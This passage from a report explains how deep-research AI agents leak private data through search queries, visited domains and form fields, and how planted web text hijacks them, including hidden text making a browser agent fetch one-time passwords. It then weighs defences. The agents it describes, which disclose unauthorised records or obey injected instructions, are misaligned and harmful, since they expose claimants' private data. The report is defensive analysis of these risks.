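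This protection depends on who can add text. If the office connects the model to its email, anyone who knows the address can add a document to the corpus by sending a message. Claimants' uploads, shared notes and comments under approved pages carry the same risk. Someone may also have planted text in a collection as large as ClimbMix before it was frozen. For each source, an auditor should ask who can write to it and who reads new material before it reaches the model.

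### What the queries give away

Suppose an office worker asks the system to check a claimant's case, with the case file in the model's context. The model searches for "savings rules recent inheritance £12,000", then for a rare illness, then for a charity in the claimant's town. Together these queries might identify the claimant even though no single one does, which privacy researchers call the mosaic effect.

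*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage through search queries with 1,001 research tasks, 790 of which required both company documents and public web pages. The tasks used invented companies and documents. In one task, a private document shows that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, and the next question asks in which year Instagram's share of some content was 15%. An agent that searches the web for both reveals the figure, because the early queries name the company and the kind of growth, and the later one contains the number.

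The researchers gave another model only the web queries, in order, as a search provider or a browser extension might see them. They counted a leak if this model could at least partly answer a private question about the company or state a private fact. The small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked in 34.0% of runs. Instructions to protect privacy had inconsistent effects across the models tested, and training a model only to get the right answers made it leak more.

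Training the model with a penalty for revealing queries reduced the leaks to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. A customer of a hosted model can't train it this way, however. The 34.0% isn't an estimate of the ordinary leak rate, because Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage leaks and let the observer see every query.

An observer can learn a lot even without reading the queries. Some organisations run an agent on their own machines for privacy, but their internet provider may still see which sites the agent visits and when. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains per question in a short burst. From records of these visits, a model reconstructed questions that matched over 73% of the originals' purpose and subject matter, by the researchers' own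 measure. After several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of the test users' 32 personal traits, such as gender or political views.

The attack still worked with 40% of the visits hidden. Decoy questions and visits to fewer sites reduced its effectiveness by only 29% on average. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had no VPN or encrypted domain lookups, which can hide the names of the sites. A hosted search tool also hides the site names from the local network because the provider's servers make the visits, but the provider then receives the queries.

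Some web agents can also fill in forms, which gives them a more direct way to disclose private data. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a form requests something the user didn't provide. In one task, the user gives the agent details for returning a purchase, but the form asks for another detail that the agent can find in the user's account. While looking for it, the agent reads other private records and may enter some of them in the form's optional fields.

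Across three agent programs and four kinds of task, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The websites used no hidden text or prompt injection, and friendly wording was often enough to get agents to disclose data. In a version of the returns task with no missing field, a form that presented extra details as useful raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 2.6% to 91.9%. The experiment tested forms, not search queries, so we can't infer from it how often a deep-research system leaks data through its searches. But it shows that an agent may send whatever it can reach, including records the user never meant it to open.

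Planted instructions are most dangerous when the agent can also reach private data. Vardanyan (2025) reports in *Building Browser Agents* that security researchers at the browser company Brave showed that text invisible to the user could make Perplexity's Comet browser fetch one-time passwords from email. The user had only asked it to summarise a page.

### Defences that lower the odds

The simplest defence is to remind the model that websites can be unreliable, but Dong and colleagues found this largely ineffective. Using a second model to remove suspicious results before the agent saw them roughly halved the attacks' success. This requires an extra model call for each set of results, and the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The filter ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which was also easy to mislead as an agent. The model could evidently recognise some bad pages when that was its only task,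 but often failed to use this ability while answering a question.

Chen and colleagues tried a longer defensive prompt that instructed three models to examine sources, compare claims across pages and look for signs of injected instructions.

| Model | Success without the prompt | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

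A prompt like this is worth adding, since it costs little. But an attacker can try many questions, and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 6.1% success rate per question, an attacker who reaches 50 questions has a 96% chance of misleading the system at least once. Even at 1%, the chance is 39%. For this reason, Vardanyan argues that developers should set an agent's limits in code instead of relying on the model to detect attacks. He has a stake in the debate because he founded a company that makes a browser agent, but the arithmetic supports his argument wherever one success would be serious.

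### Limits that don't depend on the model

Code can block some routes completely, whatever the model writes.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public search and private lookups in separate requests | Private files entering a web query | False claims from the web | Questions that alternate between files and web need a person or more code |
| Fetching only addresses already in the conversation | Private data in an address that the model makes up | Search queries, and addresses supplied by an outsider | The model can't try a likely address |
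| Egress limits (a list of the only addresses the machine may contact) | Connections to all other sites | Hosted searches, and misuse of a listed site | Staff have to maintain the list, and useful sites stay out of reach |
| Human approval of outgoing text | Only what the approver notices | Clues that look harmless one at a time | Staff time and delay |

OpenAI recommends the separation for research that also uses private records. The office would run the public search first, with no case files in the context and no tool that can open them. Code then passes the findings to a second request, which can read the files but has no web access. A planted instruction may survive in the findings and distort the second answer, but it can't make the model send the files to a website. The office also has to switch off other tools that can send data out, such as email, and avoid passing the second request's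 conversation back to the first.

Separating public searches from private requests makes the tasks in *MosaicLeaks* awkward, since many of them need a private fact to choose the next search. An office that often has such questions will lose some answers or spend staff time on them. Ordinary benefits questions are easier to separate. The public search can look up how the rules treat inherited savings, and the private request can apply the rule to the claimant. But if claimants include personal details in their questions, code or staff must remove them before the public search.

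Anthropic's fetcher follows the rule about addresses, which prevents a common kind of theft in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to put private data into a web address and open it. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considers this the most protective of the tool's rules. But he notes that the fetcher also accepts addresses in user messages, and many applications paste outsiders' text into those messages. The rule doesn't cover search queries, so a model with a private file in its context can still leak the file's contents through them.

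An allowlist for the fetcher or for the whole machine is stronger, if none of the listed sites can pass data to an outsider. Willison calls choosing such sites "a tricky proposition". A site where anyone can open an account may be a poor choice even if its articles are excellent.

Having people approve every search query takes a lot of staff time at scale. With 10,000 questions a month and eight searches each, staff would have to approve 80,000 queries. At ten seconds per query, that takes about 222 hours a month, and people who approve thousands of harmless queries will probably stop reading them closely. They would also need to see the earlier queries from the same run to notice when queries that look harmless on their own reveal private information together. Approval makes more sense for rare actions, such as submitting a form or allowing a fact from a private file into a public search.

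Code can do some of this checking. Cheong and colleagues found that when they told agents which sources and fields they were allowed to use, the agents completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed something unauthorised in 77% of those. A program that checked every field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without reducing task success any further. Such a program can compare a form with a list of the fields the task needs, but a search query is harder to check because it is free text. The office's code could reject any query containing a name, reference number or sum of money from the case file, but it would miss a query that described the case in other words.

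Of these measures, only separation restores a boundary around private files, because the request that contacts the web never contains them. The address rule and the egress limits each block one route for a leak, and approval makes a leak less likely. None of the four ensures that the public findings are true. To keep out planted claims, the office has to control who can write to the corpus, and a domain filter alone doesn't do that.
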